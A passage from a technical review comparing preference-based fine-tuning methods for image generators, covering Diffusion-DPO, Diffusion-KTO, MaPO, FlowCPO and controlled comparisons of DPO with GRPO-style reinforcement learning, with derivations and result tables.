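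Hu and colleagues measured how long the steps of a much smaller run take. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller generator, with DGPO and the GenEval reward. Each iteration used 8 prompts with 24 images each and took about ten minutes on one older GPU. Generating and scoring the images took 56% of that time. The 100 iterations produced 19,200 images, took 17 GPU-hours and raised the GenEval score from 0.426 to 0.470.

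The share of training time spent on generation and scoring varies with the method. In McAllister and colleagues' timings at 40 steps, it is only about a third of an epoch, because their training revisits every denoising step of every image, and each visit takes longer than the original step.

Hu and colleagues' method, SPROUT, tries to avoid generating images that contribute little to training. All 24 images for a prompt may succeed because it is easy, or fail because it is hard, and in both cases the advantages are zero. After each iteration, SPROUT records the size of the gradient from each prompt's group of images. It then uses a simple regression on the prompt text to predict the gradient size for all 50,000 training prompts, including those never used, and favours prompts with high predictions in the next batch. This selection adds 5 to 7% to the time of each iteration.

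SPROUT cut the number of iterations needed to reach random prompt selection's final score by a factor of 2.27, and finished at 0.483. That factor comes from the average curve of three runs, and the factors for the individual runs were 1.68, 2.55 and 1.17. When Hu and colleagues doubled the batch or trained for 200 iterations, SPROUT stayed ahead on average, but the confidence interval for its GenEval gain included zero. Prompt selection probably saves money on small runs, but nobody has shown that it does so at the scale of Flow-GRPO's experiments.

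## Fine-tuning directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on human choices without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starting from the KL-regularised objective that many RLHF-style methods share.

### How the reward model drops out

That objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(x\mid y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(y)$. Nobody can compute $Z(y)$ in practice, because it sums over every image the generator could produce for the prompt. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

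$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid y)} + \beta\log Z(y).$$

So an image's reward depends on how much more likely the ideal tuned generator is to produce it than the original was, plus a constant for the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The winner $x_w$ and the loser $x_l$ share a prompt, so the constant cancels:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l\mid y) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_w\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_l\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid y)}\right).$$

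The earlier example with the red car shows this cancellation. The original generator painted the car red in 20% of its images, and the reward was 1 for a red car and 0 for any other colour. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal tuned generator produces each red-car image 3.24 times as often as before and every other image 0.44 times as often. Taking the logarithms of these ratios and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.588 and −0.412. Both are below the true rewards by the same amount, $\beta\log Z = 0.412$, so the difference between them is still exactly 1.

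The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the generator in training, $\pi_\theta$, and looks for the weights that make the recorded human choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid y)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the generator's own log-probability ratios in place of the reward. At the start of training, the generator and its reference copy are identical, so the difference between the winner's and loser's log ratios is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The gradient then makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with more weight on pairs that the generator ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language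 model degenerate. With the weighting, DPO did at least as well as PPO on their tests of sentiment, summarisation and dialogue.

### From probabilities to denoising errors

An autoregressive image model can use this loss directly because it gives every image a probability. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) notes that the ratio is intractable for diffusion models. Many sequences of noisy images could lead to the same finished image, and the image's probability is a sum over all of them. DDPO and DPOK avoid this problem by using the steps of images they have just generated. But a preference dataset usually holds only finished images, often from another generator, so it has no recorded steps.

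Diffusion-DPO, a 2023 adaptation, replaces the missing probabilities with denoising errors. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) sets out the derivation, which first compares whole denoising paths instead of finished images. It then moves the average over paths outside the logarithm, which gives an upper bound on the original loss. Finally, because sampling the generator's own paths back from a finished image is intractable, it substitutes the forward process, which adds noise to the image.

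With $\mathcal{E}_\theta$ and $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ again standing for the new and original generators' errors in predicting the added noise, as in DGPO, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\big\{[\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x_w)] - [\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x_l)]\big\}\Big),$$

averaged over pairs, noise levels and draws of the noise. The scale factor $\kappa$ combines $\beta$ with some constants. The first bracket measures how much better the new generator denoises the winner than the original did, and the second does the same for the loser. For each update, the computer adds noise to both images at one randomly chosen level and runs both generators on them. That takes four network evaluations per pair, and nothing has to generate an image.

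For a flow model, the loss uses the velocity instead of the noise. In the convention of *Flow-GRPO*, with pure noise at $t=1$, the network's noise estimate is $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$, so the squared error in the noise is $(1-t)^2$ times the squared error in the velocity. This explains the weight $\beta(1-t)^2$ in *ColorFLUX* (2026), which applies the loss to colouring old photographs.

Stable Diffusion 3 was an early test of Diffusion-DPO on large flow models. Its developers tuned versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters for 4,000 and 2,000 iterations respectively, training only low-rank adapters. On 128 prompts, with about three human votes per comparison, raters preferred the tuned versions to their bases for both general quality and prompt following. At 512×512 resolution, the larger model's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.71. Counting and colour improved, but the score for object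 position fell from 0.40 to 0.34, so training on general preferences evidently doesn't improve every skill that GenEval measures.

### A larger margin can come with worse images

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two brackets, so a generator can reduce it while getting worse at the preferred image. Suppose that $\kappa = 1000$ and compare two possible results of training:

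| | Change in winner's error | Change in loser's error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | −0.002 | +0.001 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Generator B | +0.001 | +0.004 | 3 | 0.049 |

The loss can be the same for a generator that has learned to denoise the winner better and for one that has become worse at both images but whose error rose more on the loser.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaves like generator B. During Diffusion-DPO training, its errors on winners and losers both tended to rise while the margin grew as intended. With longer training, scores on HPS v2 and PickScore stopped improving or declined, and the images became oversaturated, with damaged textures. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models, where DPO lowered the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers on test data.

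The two images in a pair pass through the same network, so a change that spoils its predictions for the loser can also spoil them for the winner. Let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights. If training multiplies the loser's gradient by $\lambda$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the winner's error by about

$$-\eta\big(\|G_w\|^2 - \lambda\, G_w\cdot G_l\big).$$

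Fu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ at each step to stop the winner's error from rising. For example, if $\|G_w\|^2 = 1$ and $G_w\cdot G_l = 2$, ordinary DPO, with $\lambda = 1$, raises the winner's error by $\eta$, while $\lambda = 0.5$ leaves it unchanged. Computing the full gradients made training 72% slower, so their standard version estimates $\lambda$ from gradients at the network's output, with a safety margin that they tune for each generator. This adds almost no training time, but the guarantee that the winner's error won't rise becomes approximate.

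Their comparison also includes supervised fine-tuning, which means ordinary training on the winning images alone. These are average scores on the HPS v2 prompts:

| Training | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, HPS v2 | SDXL, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.047 | 0.2697 | 0.905 | 0.2900 |
| Winners only | 0.662 | 0.2838 | 0.853 | 0.2883 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.171 | 0.2743 | 1.016 | 0.2927 |
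| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.621 | 0.2827 | 1.033 | 0.2938 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the winners alone easily beats Diffusion-DPO and roughly matches the safeguarded version. On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a stronger generator, the same training makes scores worse than no training. A likely explanation is that the dataset, Pick-a-Pic, includes images from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its winners are probably better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, so imitating them helps. SDXL has less to gain from imitating them, and the contrast between winner and loser becomes more useful. Evaluations of DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 should therefore compare it with training on winners alone as well as with the untuned generator.

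Fu and colleagues also tested Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter generator that already scored 0.89 on GenEval. Training on about 33,000 pairs with plain Diffusion-DPO barely raised its HPS v2 score, from 0.2986 to 0.2997, while the safeguarded version raised it to 0.3082. GenEval stayed at 0.89 with the safeguard and fell to 0.88 without it. These scores are all automatic, so they don't measure how many of the differences people would notice.

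### Likes and dislikes instead of pairs

Websites collect far more likes and dislikes on single images than choices between two images for the same prompt. Diffusion-KTO, from Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, learns from these single labels. Its name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each image and denoising step, the method maximises

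$$\sigma\!\left(w\left[\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} - Q\right]\right),$$

where $w$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The reference point $Q$ estimates how far the generator has already moved from the original on unrelated images. To score well, a liked image has to gain more probability than that.

The function $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, so an image that the generator treats very differently from its label gets little weight in training. The DPO loss still gives such images nearly full weight. Li and colleagues compared the two shapes in a small two-dimensional experiment with one cluster of desirable points and one of undesirable points. The DPO-like version avoided the undesirable points so strongly that it also moved away from the desirable ones, much as generator B does.

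The main Diffusion-KTO experiment trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on single images taken from Pick-a-Pic's pairs. Any image that had won at least once counted as liked, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. Paid raters then chose between the trained model's images and those of other versions, on 100 prompts in four styles. They preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original generator 75% of the time, to supervised fine-tuning 72%, and to the released Diffusion-DPO model 69%.

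This is useful evidence because people did the judging, but the study collected only 300 responses across three comparisons. If they were split evenly, the 69% has a margin of error of about nine points. The likes also came from pairwise choices, so the experiment doesn't test the method on the website data that motivates it.

Kang and colleagues later compared the released models using five automatic scorers: PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, CLIP and a predictor of aesthetic ratings. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-KTO beat the original generator in 76.5% of comparisons on average, against 67.1% for Diffusion-DPO and 76.8% for Kang and colleagues' own supervised fine-tuning. Both kinds of test therefore support Diffusion-KTO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO. The evidence on training with winners alone is mixed, because Diffusion-KTO beat it on all five scorers in Li and colleagues' own automatic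 tests, with win rates from 54.6% to 72.8%.

### Preferences at each denoising step

A person may prefer an image because its car is red, even though the other image has a better layout. Diffusion-DPO still treats the preferred image as better at every noise level, including the early ones that determine the layout. D3PO has the same limitation. Like DDPO, it treats each denoising step as an action, and it applies the DPO loss to the probabilities of single steps, but it labels every step with the preference between the finished images. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the preference order can change during denoising.

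SPO fixes this by judging partly denoised images, so each step can have its own winner and loser. A reward model makes those judgments, which brings back the component that DPO was meant to remove. The reward model is also awkward to run because it works on pixels, so the diffusion model must first predict the finished image, and the latent must then be decoded. The proposed remedy, the *Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model*, uses the diffusion model itself to judge noisy latents.

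Finer labels are appealing, but those for early steps may be less reliable than a verdict on the finished image, even if they are more relevant. Early predictions give a judge little information, as Xu and colleagues' scores for unfinished images showed.

### Training without a reference model

DPO keeps the generator in training close to the original by comparing it with a frozen copy. This is a disadvantage when the preferred images look very different from anything the original produces. For example, a developer might want everything the generator draws to be a cartoon. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, call this problem reference mismatch. Lowering $\beta$ lets the generator move further from the original, but they warn that it can also damage image quality.

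Their method, MaPO, removes the frozen copy. Writing $\mathcal{E}_w$ and $\mathcal{E}_l$ for the generator's denoising errors on the winner and loser, its loss is

$$\mathcal{E}_w - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\phi(\mathcal{E}_w)-\phi(\mathcal{E}_l)\big), \qquad \phi(z) = \left(\frac{z}{e^z-1}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The first term is ordinary training on the winning image. The second rewards a gap between winner and loser, but $\phi$ stays between 0 and 1, so the gap can't grow without limit. Differentiating the loss shows that, for $\beta$ of at least 1, the weight on raising the loser's error is at most about 37% of the weight on lowering the winner's. In Diffusion-DPO the two weights are equal. MaPO should therefore be less prone to generator B's problem, though the problem is still possible.

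Hong and colleagues tested MaPO on SDXL in several settings. For cartoon style, safe content and the depiction of particular cultures, they made the preferred images with another generator, FLUX.1-Schnell, and judged the results with vision-language models. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch and was largest for style. On general preferences, where the mismatch was small, both had a PickScore of 22.9 and nearly the same HPS v2.1 score, but MaPO had a higher aesthetic score (6.34 against 6.03).

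Other measurements on SDXL are less favourable to MaPO. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, it beat the original generator 60.2% of the time on average, compared with 65.1% for Diffusion-DPO. MaPO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on aesthetics but lower on PickScore. The case for MaPO is strongest when the target style is far from the original or when memory is limited. It took 14.5% less time than Diffusion-DPO, used 17.5% less peak memory, and fitted four times as many pairs on each GPU.

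### Getting more from a fixed dataset

Kang and colleagues also use a reference model and fixed pairs, but periodically replace the reference with the current generator. They argue that a frozen reference stops the generator from exploring enough. Replacing it without limits ruined the images, because a damaged reference no longer restrains the generator. Their method therefore measures how far the reference has moved from the original and freezes the reference once that distance passes a threshold.

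They also found that the difference between the generator's error and the reference model's is much smaller at some noise levels than at others. The generator then learns little from the early denoising steps, which set the structure of the image, so they sample those steps more often during training and give them more weight.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Pick-a-Pic prompts, these changes raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate over the original generator:

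| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4% |
| More frequent early steps only | 67.8% |
| Moving reference only | 76.8% |
| Moving reference and more frequent early steps | 77.0% |
| Full method, with extra weight on early steps | 78.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the moving reference. Simpler ways of letting the generator change more didn't work. Cutting $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 hardly affected the result, and a learning rate five times higher made the images collapse. On SDXL the full method's gain was smaller, from 65.1% to 69.3%. All of these results come from the five automatic scorers, and one of them, PickScore, was trained on an earlier version of the same dataset, so the results may favour whatever Pick-a-Pic's users liked.

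In theory, a generator trained with DPO contains a reward model, which should recognise the winner in a new pair. Kang and colleagues also tested this on 5,000 pairs from outside the training data by comparing the brackets in the loss. The released Diffusion-DPO model picked the winner 48.3% of the time, no better than chance, while their version picked it 60.1% of the time. Errors measured on noisy images are imprecise, which pushes such figures towards 50%. Still, Diffusion-DPO's images had clearly improved on the automatic scores, so the improvement may come less from learned preferences than the derivation suggests.

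### New pairs and larger groups

Even with these changes, the images in a fixed dataset don't improve as the generator does. After some training, the generator may produce better images than either one in most pairs, and it may have developed faults that no pair shows. Online DPO uses the same loss but takes its pairs from the current generator, so the comparisons reflect its current mistakes. Generating those pairs takes more computation, and Liu and colleagues' online DPO still performed worse than Flow-GRPO.

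Group preference optimization replaces the pair with a larger set of scored images. DGPO does this with newly generated images and the same denoising errors as Diffusion-DPO. In a group of two images with different scores, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so DGPO's $S$ is half the difference inside Diffusion-DPO's loss, and the two losses are identical apart from constants. In a group of 24, DGPO also uses how far each image's score is above or below the average, which a choice between two images can't show.

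### What preference pairs save and what they still require

DPO with existing pairs needs no reward model and generates no samples during training. Developers can reuse public data such as the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has about 900,000 pairs for 58,000 prompts. They can also inspect every training image in advance, which isn't possible when the generator produces the images during training.

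The saving in computation is less certain. Fu and colleagues ran Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs. They timed one step at 183 seconds on an A100 GPU, so the whole run takes about 100 GPU-hours. McAllister and colleagues' reinforcement learning took a similar 90 hours, but it used a faster GPU and a newer generator, and trained only a small adapter. Other direct methods use far less data. Li and colleagues' run processed 80,000 images, counting repeats, while Fu and colleagues' run processed more than four million pairs.

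The labels also contain little information about why an image won. When a prompt asks for a red car, someone may choose the picture with a green one because the light is better, and training then makes green cars slightly more likely for that prompt. Such errors should average out over enough varied pairs, but there may never be enough pairs for a rare skill. Pairs made for a particular purpose help, as in Hong and colleagues' style experiments, if someone can supply good examples or a reliable judge.

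Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet with a fixed dataset. To learn to place a bench to the left of a car, the generator needs pairs in which exactly one image does this. If it succeeds on 24% of attempts, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did on GenEval's position prompts, about 36% of random pairs of its images will qualify. At a success rate of 1%, only 2% will. Developers can then generate many more candidates or take the correct images from a stronger generator, but using another generator's images brings back the reference mismatch that MaPO was designed to handle.

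## Preference pairs against reinforcement learning in image generation

Direct preference methods and reinforcement learning are hard to compare fairly because they usually start from different data. Gupta and colleagues left DPO out of LOOP's experiments for this reason. DPO learns from pairs collected in advance, so it depends on what those pairs cover, while LOOP queries a reward model during training and can explore images the original generator rarely made. They suggest that DPO may be competitive where a large, good preference dataset exists and that online methods may be more appropriate where it doesn't. They also call for controlled comparisons.

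Researchers can remove this difference by training DPO on pairs chosen by a reward model instead of by people. The generator makes several images for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. Both methods can then use the same kind of images and scores, but DPO loses its main advantage, which is that it needs no reward model. Such an experiment shows which method learns more from a given set of scores, but not whether a developer who already has a million human choices should use them directly or train a reward model on them.

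Even with shared scores, five things can affect the result:

- whether training uses fixed images or new ones from the current generator
- the loss, including how many of the images it uses
- the reward model, because one method may exploit its errors more than the other
- the amount of computation, which can mean images, weight updates or GPU-hours
- the original generator, which determines how much there is to gain.

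### DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) controlled most of these. The generator was Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image model, so both methods could use exact image probabilities. The researchers trained it with each method on the same 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, with four images per prompt and the same reward model. GRPO used all four images, generated by the current model during training. DPO used the best and worst of four images that the original model had generated in advance. On eight A100 GPUs with HPS as the reward model, DPO took 2.99 hours of recorded computing time, including generating and scoring the images, and GRPO took 2.92 hours.

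They repeated the comparison with five rewards. Besides HPS and ImageReward, they used UnifiedReward and a fine-tuned "outcome reward model", which are both vision-language models, and a "metric reward" made from T2I-CompBench's own scorers. They then tested the generators on T2I-CompBench, and with four of the rewards also on GenEval, whose short template prompts played no part in training. These are the average scores, out of 100:

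| Training reward | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| Outcome reward model | 55.10 | 53.11 | – | – |
| Metric reward | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

On T2I-CompBench, DPO beat GRPO with every reward, averaging 55.3 against 50.3. On GenEval, GRPO beat DPO with every reward, by 1.25 points on average. DPO with HPS or ImageReward scored slightly below the untrained model there. The GenEval gap is much less certain than the T2I-CompBench gap because the table has only one figure per setting and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs.

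These figures come from the preprint; the abstract that Tong and colleagues published at NeurIPS gives none. The preprint mixes percentages with points. It reports DPO's lead on T2I-CompBench as 11.53% on average and 7.8% at its peak, but the 7.8 is a difference in points, between 57.81 and 50.01, while 11.53 only makes sense as a relative improvement. The average lead in points is less than half that number. On GenEval, GRPO's largest lead of "2.42%" is also relative, and amounts to 1.87 points.

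The metric reward gave DPO its biggest lead, but it also trained the generator on the scorers used in the test. Excluding this reward reduces DPO's average lead from 5.0 points to 4.3, so the conclusion still holds. More surprisingly, GRPO scored slightly higher with HPS than with the metric reward. A method that had optimised its reward thoroughly should do especially well on a test with the same scorers, so GRPO's runs were probably too short to show how well it can perform.

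### Generalisation or different skills

Tong and colleagues conclude that DPO is better on prompts like those in training and that GRPO generalises better. The scores for individual skills complicate this. DPO's lead on T2I-CompBench comes mostly from shape (10.2 points on average), colour (8.4) and texture (5.0), all of which the benchmark scores with BLIP. On GenEval, the methods differed as follows, averaged over the four rewards:

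| GenEval task | Untrained | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects in two colours | 63.5 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| Counting | 54.4 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Position | 76.3 | 72.2 | 80.2 |

DPO improved colour binding on both benchmarks, so that skill carried over to new prompts. It got worse at counting, but the published T2I-CompBench results include no counting score, so DPO may have been just as bad at it on familiar prompts. The position results fit Tong and colleagues' explanation better, because DPO had a small average lead on T2I-CompBench and lost it on GenEval. The experiment shows that the two methods improved different skills, and gives weaker evidence that GRPO generalises better.

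GenEval scores also depended on the choice of reward model, varying across the four rewards by 2.72 points for DPO and 1.81 for GRPO. To test the reward models on their own, Tong and colleagues used best-of-four selection, which generates four images and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. GenEval scores were 82.14 with HPS, 82.41 with ImageReward and 84.49 with UnifiedReward. The three models ranked in the same order when used for DPO or GRPO training, which suggests that a reward model that works well on unfamiliar prompts is also better for training. But HPS and ImageReward were nearly tied each time, so the results mainly show that UnifiedReward was the best of the three.

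On GenEval's unfamiliar prompts, best-of-four selection from the untuned Janus-Pro also beat every version in the study trained with preference pairs or reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't quite fair, since selection generates four images for each one the user receives and the trained models generate one.

### More images, more prompts and more rounds

Tong and colleagues then scaled up training in three ways, always with HPS as the reward. They increased the number of images per prompt, added prompts written by GPT-4o, or repeated the training. In each new round, DPO trained on new pairs from the updated generator, and both methods used that generator as their new reference model.

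| Training | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 images per prompt | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| 8 images | 55.17 | 51.06 | 79.24 | 80.29 |
| 12 images | 54.39 | 51.85 | 77.84 | 78.99 |
| 16 images | 52.85 | 51.99 | 75.30 | 78.50 |
| 2 times the prompts | 54.12 | 50.67 | 78.88 | 80.28 |
| 3 times the prompts | 54.30 | 51.11 | 79.25 | 78.21 |
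| 1 further round | 55.07 | 50.71 | 77.63 | 79.35 |
| 3 further rounds | 55.28 | 51.45 | 77.45 | 78.21 |

(For DPO with eight images, the published GenEval average is 55.17. This looks like a misprint, since the scores for the six tasks average 79.24.)

Increasing the number of images per prompt from four to eight helped DPO by making the contrast between the best and worst image clearer, but increasing it to 16 hurt. With 16, the top-scoring image is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and DPO trains only on that image and the lowest-scoring one. GRPO trains on all 16, and its T2I-CompBench score kept rising. DPO's lead on that benchmark shrank from 3.4 points with four images to 0.9 with 16.

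More prompts improved DPO's scores on both benchmarks. Tripling the number of prompts was the only setting in which DPO overtook GRPO on GenEval. Repeated rounds of DPO raised its T2I-CompBench score but barely improved its GenEval score. GRPO's GenEval score peaked with moderate scaling and then fell, which Tong and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

### The opposite result on a flow model

Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with simpler methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using PickScore as the reward in one experiment and the GenEval reward in another. Every method generated the same number of images per prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained on the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Reward-weighted regression trained on all the images, giving more weight to those with higher scores. DPO trained on the best and worst images, as in Tong and colleagues' study. Each of these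 three methods had an offline version, which took all its images from the original generator, and an online version, which updated the generator used to produce the images every 40 training steps.

In Liu and colleagues' published training curves, Flow-GRPO did best by a wide margin on both tasks. Online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO. Supervised fine-tuning also improved over time, but reward-weighted regression didn't.

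The comparison differed between methods in ways that all favoured Flow-GRPO. Matching the number of images did not equalise computation, because Flow-GRPO trained on ten denoising steps of all 24 images in a group, while DPO trained on only two of the images. Even online DPO could be learning from a generator that was up to 40 training steps out of date. Liu and colleagues tested different noise levels and numbers of sampling steps for Flow-GRPO. For online DPO, they searched for a good value of $\beta$ and found that very small values could make training collapse. This search makes it less likely that a badly chosen setting explains why online DPO did worse. They describe no such search for the other baselines.

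Group size probably helps explain why GRPO won here after losing on T2I-CompBench. DPO uses only the best and worst images in each group, so it discards two images from a group of four but 22 from a group of 24. In Tong and colleagues' scaling test, its advantage had nearly disappeared by a group size of 16. Training length is another likely reason, since GRPO improves gradually and Janus-Pro was trained for only a few hours. The type of generator may also matter, because DPO has exact probabilities for an autoregressive model but has to estimate them from denoising errors for a flow model.

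### Separating the loss from online data

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the last explanation less convincing. Its method, DGPO, trains on groups of new images using the same denoising errors as Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DGPO raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.97, slightly above Flow-GRPO's 0.95, and trained nearly 30 times faster. A flow model can evidently learn very well from estimated probabilities. The paper argues that GRPO succeeds mainly because it compares images within a group, and that the policy gradient itself matters less.

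The experiment supports this, but the loss can't account for all of the speed-up. DGPO also uses a deterministic sampler, which gives better images for the same number of steps, and it trains on one random noise level per image instead of the whole sampling run.

Other work treats the difference between the two families as one of degree. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes DPO as the offline, pairwise form of preference alignment and GRPO as the online, group-based form. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) puts online DPO, DDPO and GRPO into a single scheme, in which the generator makes images, a reward model compares them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In its experiments, a single modification improved all three methods.

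If the losses are so closely related, the source of the images may matter more. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares online and offline DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by counting how often the trained generator beats the original on five automatic metrics. Averaged over the five, online DPO won 74.9% of the time and offline DPO 65.1%. The labels differed as well as the images, because people chose the winners in the offline pairs, which came from Pick-a-Pic, while automatic online training needs a model to choose them. That model may reward the same features as the automatic metrics, which would exaggerate the gain from online training. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the online and offline pairs with the same reward, and online DPO still did better.

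New images don't always help, though. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning on newly generated images won only 50.9% of the time, and it did substantially better with Pick-a-Pic's winners. The new images came from short sampling runs and were often worse than those in the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy its training images, so it works less well when they are poor, while DPO learns from the difference between two images and can do so even when both are poor.

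### Changing the loss on fixed pairs

*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao et al., 2026) keeps the data fixed and changes the loss. The paper groups methods by the direction of the KL divergence they aim to reduce. Flow-GRPO and the flow version of DPO use the reverse direction, which averages over images the generator currently makes. DiffusionNFT uses the forward direction, which averages over images from the target distribution. A fixed dataset can stand in for that target, so FlowCPO applies the forward direction to existing preference pairs.

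It defines two velocities from the current network $v_\theta$ and a slowly updated copy of it, $v_{\mathrm{old}}$:

$$\mu = (1-\beta)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad \nu = (1+\beta)\,v_{\mathrm{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta.$$

Training fits $\mu$ to the winning images and $\nu$, the reflection of $\mu$ around $v_{\mathrm{old}}$, to the losing images. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

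A one-dimensional example shows how FlowCPO differs from DPO. Suppose $v_{\mathrm{old}} = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the correct velocity for the winner is 1, and the correct velocity for the loser is −1. A simplified DPO loss subtracts the loser's error from the winner's, giving $(v_\theta - 1)^2 - (v_\theta + 1)^2 = -4v_\theta$. This loss keeps falling as $v_\theta$ grows, so training pushes the velocity far past the winner's. In FlowCPO, $\mu = v_\theta$ and $\nu = -v_\theta$, so the loss is $(v_\theta-1)^2 + (1-v_\theta)^2$, which is smallest when $v_\theta = 1$. The full DPO loss has a logarithm and a sigmoid that weaken the push as the margin grows, but they don't reverse it.

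When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on pairs of its own images, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval and 0.87 on text rendering, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for the flow version of DPO. With pairs from other sources, FlowCPO still had the best GenEval score, but fine-tuning on only the preferred images did better on several reward scores. So the loss matters even when the data are identical, and the best loss depends on where the pairs came from. Flow-GRPO and DGPO trained the same generator online and reached 0.95 or higher on GenEval. The studies used different settings, but the gap suggests that a better loss on fixed pairs doesn't fully replace generating new images during training.

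*ToPO* (2026) controls its comparison even more tightly. It compares a new direct preference method with Diffusion-DPO using the same starting checkpoint, data order, optimiser, $\beta$ and number of updates (500), and repeats this for three pairs of runs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new method scored higher on all five metrics. With Stable Diffusion XL, it scored higher on three, while Diffusion-DPO scored higher on PickScore and aesthetics. The ranking of two losses can therefore change with the generator. No study this tightly controlled has yet compared a direct preference method with reinforcement learning.

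### How much computation each method gets

A comparison at equal compute means little if one method's implementation is inefficient. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an ablation study that tested the main design choices in reinforcement learning for these generators. The resulting method reached a GenEval score of 0.95 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times more efficiently than Flow-GRPO. Its reported starting score, 0.24, is far below the 0.63 that Liu and colleagues measured, so training probably began with different sampling settings. At a budget of 90 GPU-hours, this method would be a much stronger alternative to DPO than Flow-GRPO would be.

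The compute needed for DPO varies just as much. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) reports that Diffusion-DPO took 249.6 H800 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 422.4 on FLUX, another flow model. GenEval scores rose only from 0.68 to 0.69 on the first and from 0.65 to 0.66 on the second. The paper's own method, also offline, took a twelfth of the GPU time and reached 0.73 and 0.69. These figures are further evidence that preference pairs don't always save compute, although DPO with general preferences doesn't target GenEval as directly as reinforcement learning with a GenEval reward does.

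The comparisons differ in what they hold constant:

| Comparison | Held constant | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, DPO and GRPO | Generator, prompts, images per prompt, reward, computing time | Loss; fixed or new images |
| Tong and colleagues, different rewards | Generator, prompts, method | Reward model |
| Liu and colleagues, online DPO and Flow-GRPO | Generator, reward, images per step | Loss; how recent the images are; computation per image |
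| Liu and colleagues, online and offline DPO | Generator, reward, loss | Fixed or new images |
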